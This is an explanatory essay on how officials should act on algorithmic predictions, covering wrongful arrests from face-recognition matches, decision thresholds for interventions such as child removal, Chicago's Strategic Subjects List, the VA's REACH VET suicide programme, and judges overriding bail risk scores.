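In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether police may arrest someone on a face match alone. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Osorio is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer relied only on face recognition and did not properly verify Osorio's identity.

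Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. (A face search does not reach that conclusion. It indicates only who might be in the picture.)

Kilmer had obtained a warrant. A warrant usually helps protect an officer from a lawsuit because a judge has approved the arrest, but it may not if the officer left out facts that would have changed the judge's decision. Meredith found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who reads only that a detective has "identified" the suspect cannot tell that the identification came from software, or ask what else supports it.

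The ruling is preliminary. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and at this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Meredith also decided that Kilmer does not, for now, have qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and it does not settle how much corroboration is enough. A detective with a match and a photo line-up could argue that he had more than an uncorroborated conclusion, although the line-up might have added almost nothing.

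Judge Richard McMonagle of Cleveland, Ohio, took a similar view in a murder case. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that police had used a match from Clearview AI to get a search warrant. McMonagle compared the match to an anonymous tip, which is not enough for probable cause by itself, and threw out the evidence.

The comparison is useful because courts already have rules for corroborating anonymous tips. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers found a young man matching that description and searched him. The Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful, even though he had a gun, because the description showed only that the caller could identify him, not that the caller knew about a crime. Likewise, a witness can confirm that a suspect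 resembles the person in a video without confirming that they are the same person.

### The Dillon and Lipps cases

Robert Dillon's case is also still in court. It began in November 2023, when a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The local police asked the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office to run a face search on security footage. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reports that the search returned a "93 percent match" with Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away. Police arrested him in August 2024. He spent one night in jail and used his truck as security to pay for his release. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

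Dillon alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant left out evidence in his favour. A witness had described the culprit as a regular customer, which would be very unlikely for someone who lived so far away. Police had also searched a number plate database and found no sign of his vehicles in the area around the time of the incident. This is weaker evidence, because cameras do not cover every road and a culprit could have used another car. Dillon also denied ever having been to Jacksonville Beach, and alleges that his distinctive physical features did not match the suspect's. He further alleges that the witness who picked his photograph had not seen the crime.

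Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was in jail for much longer. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a series of bank frauds, and software had linked her to them. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that she spent six months in jail. Some coverage gives 108 days, which may cover only the time before her transfer to North Dakota. Lipps says she is innocent and is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. Her claims about what the police did wrong are still allegations.

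Dillon and Lipps both lived far from the crimes, as did several others on the list that Dillon's lawyers compiled. Such matches are predictable when police search a database that covers a whole state or country, since most people in it live somewhere else. Police can usually check the distance on the day of the match. It does not prove innocence, because people travel to commit crimes, so police can then look for a hotel booking, a phone record or other sign that the person made the journey.

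### Policies that treat a match as "only a lead"

Many police departments already have a rule against relying on a match alone. Osorio's complaint describes such a rule in Florence, under which a match could provide leads but not establish identity by itself. A Jacksonville Beach policy in force since April 2022 described results from the FACES system as "strictly investigative leads" and required any action to be based on the agency's own decision about identity and "not solely" on the search.

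An officer can follow that wording and still have no independent evidence. If the officer compares the photographs and agrees with the software, the agency has arguably made its own decision about identity. Dillon's lawyers point out that the policy did not explain what evidence officers needed before applying for a warrant, how to set up a line-up after a face search, or what to tell the judge. It also did not require a supervisor to review the warrant application.

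Officers also have practical reasons to corroborate too little. A line-up may take an hour, while a phone company may take weeks to answer a request for records. Some officers may believe that a witness's choice is enough, and others may knowingly break a rule. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes a complaint alleging that an officer in Reno, Nevada, testified that a match required corroboration and that he had none.

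A breach can also be hard to detect. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes police reports that attribute an identification to a review of footage and "subsequent investigation" without mentioning the software. A judge or defence lawyer who reads such a report may assume that the suspect was first identified in the line-up, and give the line-up far too much weight.

A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet limits police to algorithms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has evaluated. It also requires departments to record their searches and set a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups, but leaves the percentage blank for them to fill in. Better software would reduce false matches, but a high accuracy figure does not show whether a particular match is right, especially when the probe image is poor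 or the database is large.

A more useful rule would define corroboration and exclude any evidence derived from the match. According to Dillon's complaint, Detroit and Indiana forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. At least 20 American jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have gone further and banned police use of facial recognition.

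The main argument for putting the rule in a statute is that a department can change or ignore its own policy, and breaking an internal policy does not by itself make an arrest unconstitutional. A statute could also require police to tell the judge about the search. But a badly written statute could make things worse. If it required only "additional evidence", officers could treat a line-up as legal proof that they had done enough. A ban would avoid this problem, but police would lose leads that help them solve cases.

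Judges can apply the stricter test without waiting for legislation. In *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, the National Center for State Courts advises judges to assess such evidence rigorously even when they have to decide quickly. Judges would catch most weak applications by asking how police first came to suspect this person and what evidence they have that does not depend on the match.

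### Stops based on driving patterns

Police can make the same mistake when software flags the way someone drives. Number-plate cameras can record where a car has been, and an analyst or program can search the records for patterns that resemble smuggling, such as short trips to a border town. Cushing, in *probable cause*, quotes a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and other data. The units passed the results to local police, who stopped drivers they did not suspect of any specific crime.

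Smuggling is rare, so even a driver who fits an informative pattern is unlikely to be smuggling. Suppose one driver in 10,000 on a road is carrying drugs, and the pattern is 100 times as common among smugglers as among other drivers. A flagged driver then has about a 1% chance of carrying drugs. The judges in the earlier survey put reasonable suspicion, the standard for a brief stop, at about 30%.

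Police can often stop the car anyway, because under *Whren v. United States* (1996) an officer who sees a traffic violation may stop the driver, whatever the officer's real motive. But drifting across a lane marking does not corroborate the flag, because innocent drivers do it too. Finding the driver on the road to the border does not corroborate it either, because that trip is part of the pattern that was flagged. A reliable informant's report that this car is carrying drugs would be independent evidence if the informant did not hear about the car from the police.

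Courts allow officers to base suspicion on a combination of facts that are innocent on their own. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a Border Patrol stop of a minivan in Arizona. The driver was on a back road that smugglers used, while agents were changing shifts, and the children in the back were waving in an odd, mechanical way. But the agent had seen much of this himself and could explain why it made him suspicious.

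The law review article *Plausible Cause* argues that probable cause depends on explanation rather than statistics. Police must be able to say why the facts point to wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine their reasons. An officer told only that a car is "suspicious" may be unable to give such reasons. A brief stop also requires specific facts, so the officer should ask which trips led to the flag and whether a job, a relative or a hospital appointment could explain them.

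Police may also need a warrant to search the travel records. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against police who had searched a driver's records in the Flock camera network without one, and called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance". The ruling concerns access to the data, so getting a warrant would not make the travel pattern stronger evidence of smuggling.

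## Choosing a response that fits the probability

Even after checking a prediction against other evidence as far as time allows, an official usually still has only a probability. Whether it is high enough to act on depends on the intervention. A 14% risk of serious harm to a child can justify visiting the family but not removing the child.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the event will occur if nobody acts. H is the harm of acting needlessly, when the event would not have occurred. B is the net benefit of acting when it would have occurred, after subtracting any harm the action does in those cases. Acting is better than doing nothing when:

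p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging this gives the action threshold, the probability above which acting is worthwhile:

p = H ÷ (H + B)

The unit does not matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. If the distress of a needless home visit (H) is 1, and the benefit of visiting a child who would otherwise come to serious harm (B) is 20, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. A needless removal is much worse for a family. If H is 10 and B is still 20, the threshold is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%.

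The table applies both to 100 families with a risk of 14%, the same figure as for the fraud alerts earlier.

| | Home visit | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold | 4.8% | 33% |
| Benefit to the 14 children in danger | 280 | 280 |
| Harm to the other 86 families | 86 | 860 |
| Net result | +194 | −580 |

These values are invented, and many people would put the harm of a needless removal well above 10. If that harm were set at 60, the threshold would be 75%, the figure that judges in the earlier survey gave for clear and convincing evidence.

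An action that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another action may be better still. At a risk of 40%, removal passes its threshold, but on these values a visit would do as much good with a tenth of the harm. Removal makes sense only if it protects the child better than a visit does. If the benefit of a visit is 12 instead of 20, removal adds 8 in benefit and 9 in harm compared with a visit, so it is the better choice only when the risk is above 9 ÷ 17, or 53%.

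The formula also needs a calibrated probability of the harm itself, not of a proxy such as court-ordered removal. A court may require evidence about the particular child no matter how high p is.

### Who sets the values

H and B are value judgements, so the agency that answers to the public should set them, within the law. It should first hear from caseworkers, families it has investigated and adults who grew up in care. If each screener chose their own values, similar families would be treated differently depending on who answered the phone. The model's developers can advise on the effects of each threshold.

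A vendor's default threshold can set these values without anyone discussing them. If software sends an alert at a 5% risk and staff act on every alert, the agency is treating one needed action as worth 19 needless ones. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, mention a study that used a 50% threshold to identify problem police officers, which implied that missing a problem officer was exactly as bad as flagging a good one.

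The vendor may also have chosen the threshold for a different intervention. A 5% threshold might suit a phone call, but an agency that uses the same alert to suspend benefits needs a much higher one. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) found that the better model could also depend on the threshold. A general suicide model predicted firearm suicides better at the highest threshold, while a firearm-specific model did better at lower ones.

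Lowering the threshold for a warning does not necessarily lead to more action. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a judge who can respond to only so many "high risk" warnings and follows a smaller share of them as they become more common. The model is theoretical, and Raji and Liu explored it with simulations based on a Wisconsin court experiment, but it fits what hospitals report about alert fatigue.

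People can often agree on a response without agreeing exactly on the values used to choose it. If B is 20 and people's values for a needless removal range from 5 to 40, their thresholds range from 20% to 67%, so all would reject removal at a probability of 14%. If their values for a needless visit range from 0.5 to 3, the highest threshold is 13%, so all would visit. Some critics reject this kind of calculation because people will never agree on the values. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) replies that someone who thinks a good decision cannot be defined should not be trying to evaluate decisions at all. That is a little harsh, since people can agree that a decision was terrible without agreeing on a formula.

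### High risk does not mean the intervention will help

B is easy to overestimate because it depends on whether the intervention works. If the intervention does nothing for the people who need help, B is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no prediction can justify acting.

A risk score usually estimates what will happen without the intervention. The intervention's benefit is the difference between that outcome and the outcome with the intervention, and nobody can observe both for the same person. Raji and colleagues point out that a prediction is enough when the intervention's effect is already known. Someone who knows that umbrellas keep people dry only needs to predict rain. Officials rarely know the effects of home visits or supervision before trial that well.

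The people at highest risk are not always those who benefit most. If a support programme lowered one group's risk of homelessness from 40% to 38%, and another's from 15% to 5%, every 100 places would prevent two cases in the first group and ten in the second. An agency might still choose the first group, on the principle that the worst-off should come first. Raji and colleagues accept this value as legitimate, but say agencies should choose it openly rather than by adopting an existing tool. Many American homelessness services adopted the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability questionnaire, after the federal government required some formal system of priorities, although the resources to validate it widely had been lacking.

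A prediction also may not show what kind of help a person needs. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, give the example of a college that wants fewer students to drop out. Some students work too many hours and need financial aid, while others lack the necessary maths and need tutoring. Midterm grades may predict who will leave, but a diagnostic maths test or a question about jobs is more useful for choosing how to help them.

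Their model allows a numerical example. Of 1,600 hypothetical students, 300 have only the money problem, 300 have only the maths problem, 100 have both, and 900 have neither. Students stay only if they have neither problem. The college can fix one problem per student, and each fix costs half the value of one retained student.

| What the college knows | Best use of the information | Students retained | Cost | Net value |
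|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will drop out | Tutor all 700 | 300 | 350 | −50, so do nothing |
| Who works too many hours | Give aid to those 400 | 300 | 200 | +100 |
| Who has only the maths problem | Tutor those 300 | 300 | 150 | +150 |

Here, even a perfect prediction would not help the college choose a response, but asking one question about jobs would. Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that, in their model, predicting the outcome is the best guide to action only if a single action is decisive. The proof assumes that the college knows how each problem affects the outcome, which real colleges know only roughly.

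Results from real programmes are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested little or no effect. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended the employment programme likely to help each jobseeker most. An agency therefore needs to compare outcomes with and without the whole programme, including what its staff do with the predictions.

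### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people at high risk of gun violence. The model behind the first version of this Strategic Subjects List predicted who would become a homicide victim. Its only two inputs counted a person's links, through joint arrests, to people who had later been killed. Headquarters then adjusted the list using its own intelligence.

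The department told commanders to act on the list but gave them little guidance on how to do so. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at police management meetings. In over two-thirds of the presentations, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts just told officers to make contact with the people on it. One district sent a commander and a representative of a non-profit to warn people that they were in danger, but this reached less than 5% of the list.

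Saunders and colleagues had no randomised control group, so they built a comparison group from 17,754 people with an arrest record and at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrests, risk score and other respects. After a year, the people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to have been killed or shot. They were 39% more likely to have had contact with the police, and 2.88 times as likely to have been arrested for a shooting. Homicides in the city were falling, but they had begun to fall before the list came out.

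The figure for shooting arrests is based on only nine people from the list. Police told the researchers that they had looked through the list for suspects after shootings, which could explain the difference. Using the list this way may have helped solve some crimes, but it treated a prediction that someone might be killed as a reason to suspect them. Saunders and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the list caused more shootings, though they could not rule it out.

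The predictions were also weak. Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year were on the list. About 0.7% of the people on it were killed, compared with 0.4% of people who had links to victims but were not on it. At a risk of 0.7%, an action is worthwhile only if B is at least 142 times H. Effective protection from a shooting might meet that test, because it could save a life. Extra police contact without a plan had no known benefit to outweigh its harm. We cannot tell from the study whether a better plan would have worked.

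### Outreach to veterans at risk of suicide

Since 2017 the US Veterans Health Administration has used predictions to offer help. Its REACH VET programme scores patients every month and flags the 0.1% at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide, about 6,000 people nationally. A coordinator alerts the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient. An official's version of the call, quoted in Government Executive (2025), includes the words "we'd like to offer you resources". Clinicians may also help the patient write a safety plan for what to do in a crisis.

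Unlike in Chicago, staff had a defined task and managers tracked whether they did it. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, reports that clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 99% in September 2021, when 89% of the attempts succeeded.

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) covered 173,313 patients. Patients often enter the top group during a crisis, so many would improve without any outreach. The researchers therefore also looked at patients whom the model would have flagged before the programme began, and at patients just below the cutoff in both periods.

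| Fall in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, from the six months before selection to the six months after | Before the programme | During the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% of risk | 7 points | 10 points |
| Next 0.2% | 3 points | 4 points |
| Difference | 4 points | 6 points |

The programme was associated with an extra fall in attempts of two percentage points, or five after adjustment for age and sex. New safety plans became more common, and admissions to psychiatric wards fell slightly. The size of the effect on attempts is uncertain because the adjustment more than doubled it and the groups' trends already differed slightly.

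There is no evidence so far that the programme reduces deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed patients for up to two years and estimated that the suicide rate was 25% higher with the programme after one year and 8% lower after two. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The interval around the two-year estimate ran from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. Detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients.

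Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, applied the original REACH VET model to patient records from 2018. Within 30 days, 0.054% of flagged patients died by suicide, and 5.2% attempted or died by suicide. Outreach was already under way and may have prevented some cases. Even so, 98.1% of suicides were among patients the model had not flagged, so most prevention has to reach people outside the flagged group.

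At a 5.2% risk, an action is worthwhile if its benefit is at least 18 times its harm. A considerate phone call probably meets that threshold. Locking up every flagged patient in a psychiatric ward would not, because about 95 in 100 would not attempt or die by suicide that month.

The agency replaced the model in June 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the old version gave extra weight to being a white man and left out military sexual trauma, which far more women than men report. The new version includes sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and leaves out race. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes the new version as better at identifying cases, but does not report whether it has improved patients' outcomes. KTVU's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention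 report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reports that suicide rates have fallen among veterans enrolled in the agency's health care and risen among those who are not. REACH VET covers so few patients that other causes probably explain most of the difference.

### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to tools that use machine learning to predict people's futures and base decisions on the predictions. They examined eight such tools, including COMPAS, and found recurring flaws that better technology cannot easily fix. One is the gap between predicting an outcome and choosing how to intervene. A court that predicts missed hearings to choose between release and jail may never consider whether a reminder or a bus fare would bring the defendant to court. Wang and colleagues conclude that any tool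 of this kind is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws. In a 2024 version, they argue that such tools "fail on [their] own terms", judged by the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers claim for them.

The usual reply is that decisions made without a model also rest on predictions. A judge who jails a defendant as dangerous is predicting what the defendant would do if released, usually without any record of how often such predictions come true. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a tool with the rules, priority categories and personal discretion that the agency would otherwise use, which they call the "bureaucratic counterfactual".

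This comparison is right but does not fully answer the objection. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that agencies have procedures to restrain individual officials, such as duties to give reasons and correct mistakes. A tool that predicts better than a judge could still make decisions worse if it weakened those protections. A more accurate forecast also does not show that jail is the best way to get someone to court.

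The burden of proof that Wang and colleagues place on developers seems right for detention or the removal of a child. It is too strict for a phone call that offers help, because an unnecessary call does little harm. An agency should still check that the help works, because staff could spend that time on other patients.

### A ladder of responses

Officials often have more choices than acting or doing nothing. Before trial, for example, a judge may be able to release a defendant without conditions, require supervision, set bail or order detention. The table lists responses roughly from least to most coercive.

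| Response | Examples | Can the official reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Further inquiry | Checking the inputs, phoning a teacher, looking at the image behind a school weapon alert | Almost entirely |
| Offer of help | A call to a veteran, a reminder of a court date, free childcare | Yes, and the person can refuse |
| Closer observation | Hourly checks on a patient, regular check-ins before trial | Yes, but not the lost time or privacy |
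| Compulsory inquiry | An unannounced home visit, a demand for bank records, a police stop | The official can end it but cannot undo the intrusion |
| Temporary restriction | A suspended benefit, an arrest, an emergency removal before a hearing | Partly, since a job or flat may be gone |
| Lasting coercion | Detention until trial, long-term removal of a child | Rarely in full |

The official should choose the least coercive response that is likely to deal with the danger. The more coercive responses further down the table require a higher probability, or evidence that milder ones will not work. A first visit that finds nothing does not make the same score stronger evidence of danger. Refusing help is not evidence of danger either, since people refuse for many reasons, including distrust of the agency.

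Some mild responses are more coercive than they look. A parent may feel unable to refuse help from an agency that can ask a court to take their child. A friendly visit from an officer may frighten someone on a police list, and neighbours may notice it. H should include these effects.

### When delay is dangerous

Further inquiry takes time, and a child or patient may come to harm in the meantime. Suppose a reliable check is available that does little harm itself. Let L be the extra harm that waiting for the result would cause if the danger is real. Acting immediately is better than waiting only when p is above:

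H ÷ (H + L)

This is the earlier formula with the harm of delay in place of the full benefit of acting. For a removal with H = 10, if the harm of a day's delay is only 1, immediate removal makes sense only when the probability is above 91%, because a day's inquiry can spare most families a needless removal at little risk. If the harm of delay is 15, because someone is threatening the child now, the threshold falls to 40%. It can't fall below the original 33% unless waiting does more harm than never acting.

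Urgency therefore lowers the threshold only for actions that prevent harm during the delay. An imminent threat to a child can justify moving the child to a safe place tonight, but not deciding where the child will live next year. If a patient with a sepsis alert looks seriously ill, a doctor can take blood for tests, start antibiotics before the results come back, and stop them if the results point to something else.

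An official who has to act before the facts are clear should keep investigating and set a deadline for reviewing the action. If nobody has found supporting evidence by then, the action should normally end. Agencies can also investigate faster. The American Legion (2026), a veterans' organisation, reports that in March 2026, 96% of veterans whom staff considered at risk of suicide completed a full evaluation and support plan within 24 hours. When checks are that quick, officials face fewer cases in which they must decide whether to use coercion before they know if the danger is real.

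## Deciding whether to follow or override the prediction

Choosing a response by its threshold assumes that the model's probability is right, but an official may believe it is wrong for this person. A judge may override a low score because they think the defendant is dangerous, or a caseworker may override a high score because they think the family is coping. Sometimes this corrects an error that the model could not have avoided, but studies suggest that most bail judges replace a better estimate with a worse one when they override.

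### The broken leg

Psychologists distinguish actuarial judgement, which applies a fixed formula to recorded facts, from clinical judgement, in which a person weighs the facts in their head. Paul Meehl compared the two in a 1954 book and found that formulas did at least as well as experts in nearly all of about 20 studies. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did clearly better in only a small minority.

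Much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. If two defendants have the same age, charge and record, a model that uses only those facts gives them the same score. Mullainathan writes that judges, by contrast, differ widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and that one judge may treat similar cases differently from day to day.

Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the prediction. The formula can't account for the injury, because broken legs are too rare to appear in the data behind it.

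In 1989 Paul Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that experts who are free to make exceptions to a model's predictions make too many. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases contain a decisive fact that the model lacks. An official spots 45 of them, but also mistakenly sees a decisive fact in 190 of the other 950 cases. If the official overrides the model in all 235 cases, only 19% of the overrides rest on a real exception, even though the official catches 90% of the real ones.

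### Outcomes nobody can observe

To find out whether overrides are right, researchers have to compare them with outcomes, but many of those outcomes are missing in the courts. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those released (20%) reoffend before trial. Nobody can observe what the other 300 would have done if released. If the court had released all 1,000, the reoffending rate could have been anywhere from 14%, if none of the 300 reoffended, to 44%, if all of them did.

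Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a decision, such as a judge's choice to release or jail someone, determines which outcomes anyone records. The problem also distorts what judges learn from experience. They will probably hear about it if someone they release commits a robbery, but they never find out if someone they jailed would have stayed out of trouble.

Child protection agencies have a milder version of the problem. Hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency investigated the family, but an investigation may prevent an injury.

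### A simulation with New York's bail records

Researchers can get around the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that all its judges see similar defendants. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 200 of them reoffend. Researchers then use a model to pick the 200 riskiest of the 900. Because all 200 were released, the records show how many reoffended, which was 80. If the lenient judge had jailed them as well, 700 defendants would have been free and 120 would have reoffended. A strict judge who also released 700 of 1,000 saw 140 reoffend, so using the model would have led to 20 fewer reoffenders with the same number released.

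*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges' decisions with a model's predictions, using records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City. According to *Reducing Crime with AI*, a newsletter summary by Technotrends, the city could have cut its jail population by 40% without an increase in crime. Crime here mainly meant missing a hearing, the outcome the model predicted. Judges were releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

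Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in national data. They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that a key problem was that judges treated noise as information. This fits the finding, described earlier, that defendants' faces help to predict whom judges jail.

None of the judges saw the model, so the 40% measures only how much better someone could have done by following its predictions exactly. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a tool may predict better than judges on its own and still fail to improve their decisions when they receive its predictions as advice.

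### A randomised trial with one Wisconsin judge

A randomised trial can test the advice itself. Suppose a court randomly splits 2,000 defendants into two equal groups, and the judge sees a score for only one group. The judge can err by releasing someone who reoffends or by detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Nobody can count the second kind of error directly, but random assignment means that roughly the same number of people in each group would reoffend if released. The difference in total errors between the groups does not depend on that number.

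| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and reoffended | 140 | 120 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 560 | 580 |
| Detained | 300 | 300 |
| Total errors, if 200 in each group would reoffend when released | 380 | 340 |
| Total errors, if 400 in each group would reoffend when released | 180 | 140 |

In this invented example, the score prevents 40 errors either way. The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for instance, a judge told defendants their scores and this frightened some of them into behaving.

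*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail, which a defendant must deposit before release, and a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court. A formula combined the tool's three risk scores with local policy to recommend one or the other. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and decided the other 943 without it.

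The recommendation had little effect. The judge's decisions matched it in 76% of cases when it was available and 70% when it was not. The share of defendants who received cash bail stayed at about 25%, and there was no detectable change in the share of wrong decisions. When recommendations were available, the judge rejected 48% of those for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool every time would have led to worse decisions than the judge's for both missed hearings and violent crime, mainly because the tool would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. A large language model of the time also did worse than the judge.

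The two studies made different comparisons, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the one from New York. The New York researchers built a new model from a very large dataset and asked how many fewer people the city could jail without an increase in crime. Dane County's tool uses nine simple factors, and it recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, far more often than the judge imposed it. Some of the tool's extra errors may come from a strict cutoff in the local formula rather than from poor scores. The Dane County analysis also counts needless cash bail and a missed offence as equally bad, which a county might reasonably dispute. As Grimon and Mills note, the trial evaluated a single judge, who may have been unusually good at these decisions or unusually unwilling to follow the tool.

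### Which judges override well

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides by many judges, who received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and could reject it. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges detained 12% of the low-risk defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of the high-risk defendants whom it would have detained. These proportions are close to those for the Wisconsin judge.

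Some judges may override the algorithm because they think the court should tolerate more risk, even though they accept the predictions, and so they release more people. Others may override it because they think a prediction is wrong for a particular defendant. Angelova and colleagues separated these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have offended or missed a hearing if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release. Because both release the same share of defendants, a judge would do worse than the algorithm on this test only by predicting less accurately, not by being more lenient.

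One study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Uninformed overrides do harm because they detain low-risk people and release high-risk ones. Suppose the defendants an algorithm would release have a 10% risk of reoffending, and those it would detain have a 40% risk. A judge who picks ten people at random from each group and reverses the decisions would, on average, prevent one offence and allow four.

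The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. All the judges could see information the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charge and the defendant's mental health. Angelova and colleagues give suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of such information when it was relevant and were less likely to overreact to striking details. This is probably the most useful finding in this literature for a judge deciding when to trust their own view, because it suggests that a relevant fact the algorithm lacks is a better reason to override it than an impression of the case.

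Recommendations can also change decisions without giving judges new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in only some bail cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation for lenient bail raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, emphasises that the risk predictions themselves had not changed. Albright suggests that judges who release someone on official advice may expect less blame if it goes wrong. Some judges followed the advice more than others, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

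Virginia began giving judges risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk people from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges responded by giving shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but they detected no overall reduction in imprisonment or reoffending. Judges were often more lenient with young defendants than the scores indicated. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but many judges also regard it as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrides a score for this reason may accept its estimate of the risk but believe that a young person deserves less punishment.

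Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their wider review that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Courts have therefore gained less from them than the simulations projected, and frequent overrides are probably one reason.

### A trial in Colorado

The evidence from child protection is more encouraging, though less certain than some accounts suggest. Grimon and Mills ran a trial covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five workers meet each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For roughly half of the families, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care. Families stayed in the same group if they were reported again. Workers did not have to look at the score, but according to their notes they did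 so in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The main outcome was an index combining six kinds of later hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). The true effect could plausibly be anything from no reduction to a fall of about 40%. Grimon and Mills had named the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index.

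These figures come from the February 2026 version, which corrects earlier drafts. One draft reported highly significant reductions in health gaps between children by race, ethnicity, sex and income. That result came from a problem with a command in the statistical software, and the reductions are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Another draft reported that workers who had the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring families relative to low-scoring ones. That difference disappeared after the researchers removed 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool.

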